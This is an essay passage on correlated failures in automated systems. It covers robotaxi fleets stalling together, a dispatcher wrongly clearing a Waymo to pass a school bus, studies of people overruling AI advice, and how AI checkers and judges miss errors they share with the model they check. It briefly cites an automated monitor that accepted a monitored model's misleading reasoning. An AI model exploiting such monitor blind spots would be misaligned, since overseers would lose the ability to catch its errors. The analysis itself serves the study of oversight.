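Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and each one fails on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail on a typical day, and there will almost never be more than 25. If every failure has the same cause, no cars will fail on 99% of days, and all 1,000 will fail on the other three or four days a year. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, and each car has the same failure rate.

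Real fleets lie somewhere in between. For *n* cars that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures in a day is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. In this fleet, a ρ of 0 gives a variance of 9.9, so the number typically varies by about 3 cars around the average of 10. A ρ of only 0.05 gives a variance of about 504, and a typical variation of about 22 cars. A correlation too weak to notice between two cars can matter a great deal among a thousand.

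Whether this makes the fleet more dangerous depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If a thousand stalled cars do a hundred times as much harm as ten, it is enough to compare averages. But suppose the city's crews can clear 25 cars a day. They would clear nearly all the cars that failed independently, but if a shared cause stalled a thousand at once, they would leave 975 standing that day, some of them in front of ambulances. In San Francisco, the dispatchers and the emergency telephone line both had limits like this, and the power cut exceeded them.

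People's failures aren't independent either. Fog, ice and New Year's Eve affect many drivers at once, and the dark signals of 20 December caused jams among human drivers too. But people differ in what they notice and how they respond, while cars running the same software release may respond in much the same way. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, November 2026) reported that several Waymos had stalled on flooded streets in a storm and that the company had suspended service in the city.

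Shared causes also weaken the evidence from a long safe record. Waymo's statistical margins treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for ordinary crashes. But for faults that make many cars crash on the same day, the strength of the evidence depends on how many days the fleet has been exposed to them. Suppose Waymo's six years of public service, or about 2,200 days, have included no such day. If the risk had been constant, one could be 95% confident only that these days come less often than about 3 in 2,200, or once every two years. A larger fleet doesn't add days of exposure any faster, though it adds miles faster, and new software may bring new faults.

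### Whether people notice machine errors

A remote dispatcher is supposed to catch the machine's errors, but on 12 January 2026 a dispatcher in Michigan introduced one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that met a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the dispatcher a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The dispatcher answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended.

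Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, so the machine looks no worse than the people around it if we count only who broke the law. The case is worse as a test of human supervision. Deferring to a person helps only if that person does better than the machine on the cases that reach them, as in the off-switch game.

Experiments show how hard it is for people to tell when to overrule an AI's advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Participants' corrections did more harm than good, since they would have scored higher by accepting all the AI's answers.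 In another experiment, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%.

The difference fits the wider pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found, in which combining people and AI tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. People seem to catch a machine's errors most reliably in subjects where they need its help least. If that holds generally, people will tend to catch a smaller share of machines' errors as machines overtake them, although there will also be fewer errors to catch.

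Knowing a subject does not guarantee that a person will catch a machine's mistakes. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The researchers designed one business problem so that the model would probably get it wrong, but a consultant who read all the material carefully could solve it. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. On other tasks, the model made consultants faster and improved their work, which may partly explain the errors, because people easily trust a tool that has just helped them.

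Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of trust in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They told people whether a respondent had got one question right or wrong, and asked what that implied about another question. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had persuaded them to rely on it for things it couldn't do.

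This kind of inference usually works with people, because someone who can explain a theorem can almost certainly count letters too. Its failure with language models supports part of Schneier and Sanders's argument about safeguards. The models in all these experiments are now old, and the gaps in their abilities have changed, but people's habit of judging a machine as if it were a colleague has probably changed more slowly.

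### Using one AI to check another

If people catch too few errors, another AI might check the work. It doesn't get bored, and companies can buy as much of it as they like. But, as with majority voting, a second AI helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Unlike error consistency, this measure takes account of which wrong answers the models gave. That matters for a checker, who can tell that something is wrong when two answers differ, but not when two identical wrong answers seem to confirm each other. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two unrelated models that both get it wrong will choose the same answer a third of the time. On one set of test questions, the models chose the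 same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

The overlap in wrong answers was greater between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, and between more accurate models, including those from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap may arise because one wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others, so two good models that narrowly miss will both choose it. Even then, a model checking the other's answer would fail to catch the error.

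A second model can catch far fewer of the first model's errors if the two tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second, equally accurate model answers the same questions, and someone investigates whenever the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will be wrong on about 10 of the first model's 100 errors and will give the same wrong answer on about 3, so about 97% of the errors are caught. Now suppose that the second model is wrong on 50 of those 100 questions and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the 50. The catch rate falls to 70%, although neither model has become less accurate.

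Often the second model grades the first one's answer instead of working out its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) tested this arrangement by having models such as Gemma 2 27B judge the answers of dozens of others. The judges tended to favour models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who picks the model such a judge rates highest may therefore pick one whose errors the judge can't detect. The automated monitor in the Claude incidents failed in a related way when it accepted the reasoning that had misled the model it was monitoring.

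Using a checker from another company should help somewhat, but less as models improve, if Kim and colleagues are right. A person is a more independent checker, at least on the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied. But there are far too few people to check everything, so companies will be tempted to send them only the cases on which two models disagree. In the example with the 70% catch rate, people would then see none of the 30 shared errors, which only they were likely to notice. The two models would agree on 880 answers, and a person who checked 100 of those at random would find about 3 of the errors. Most of the errors would remain uncorrected, but the check would show roughly how many there were among the answers on which the models agreed.
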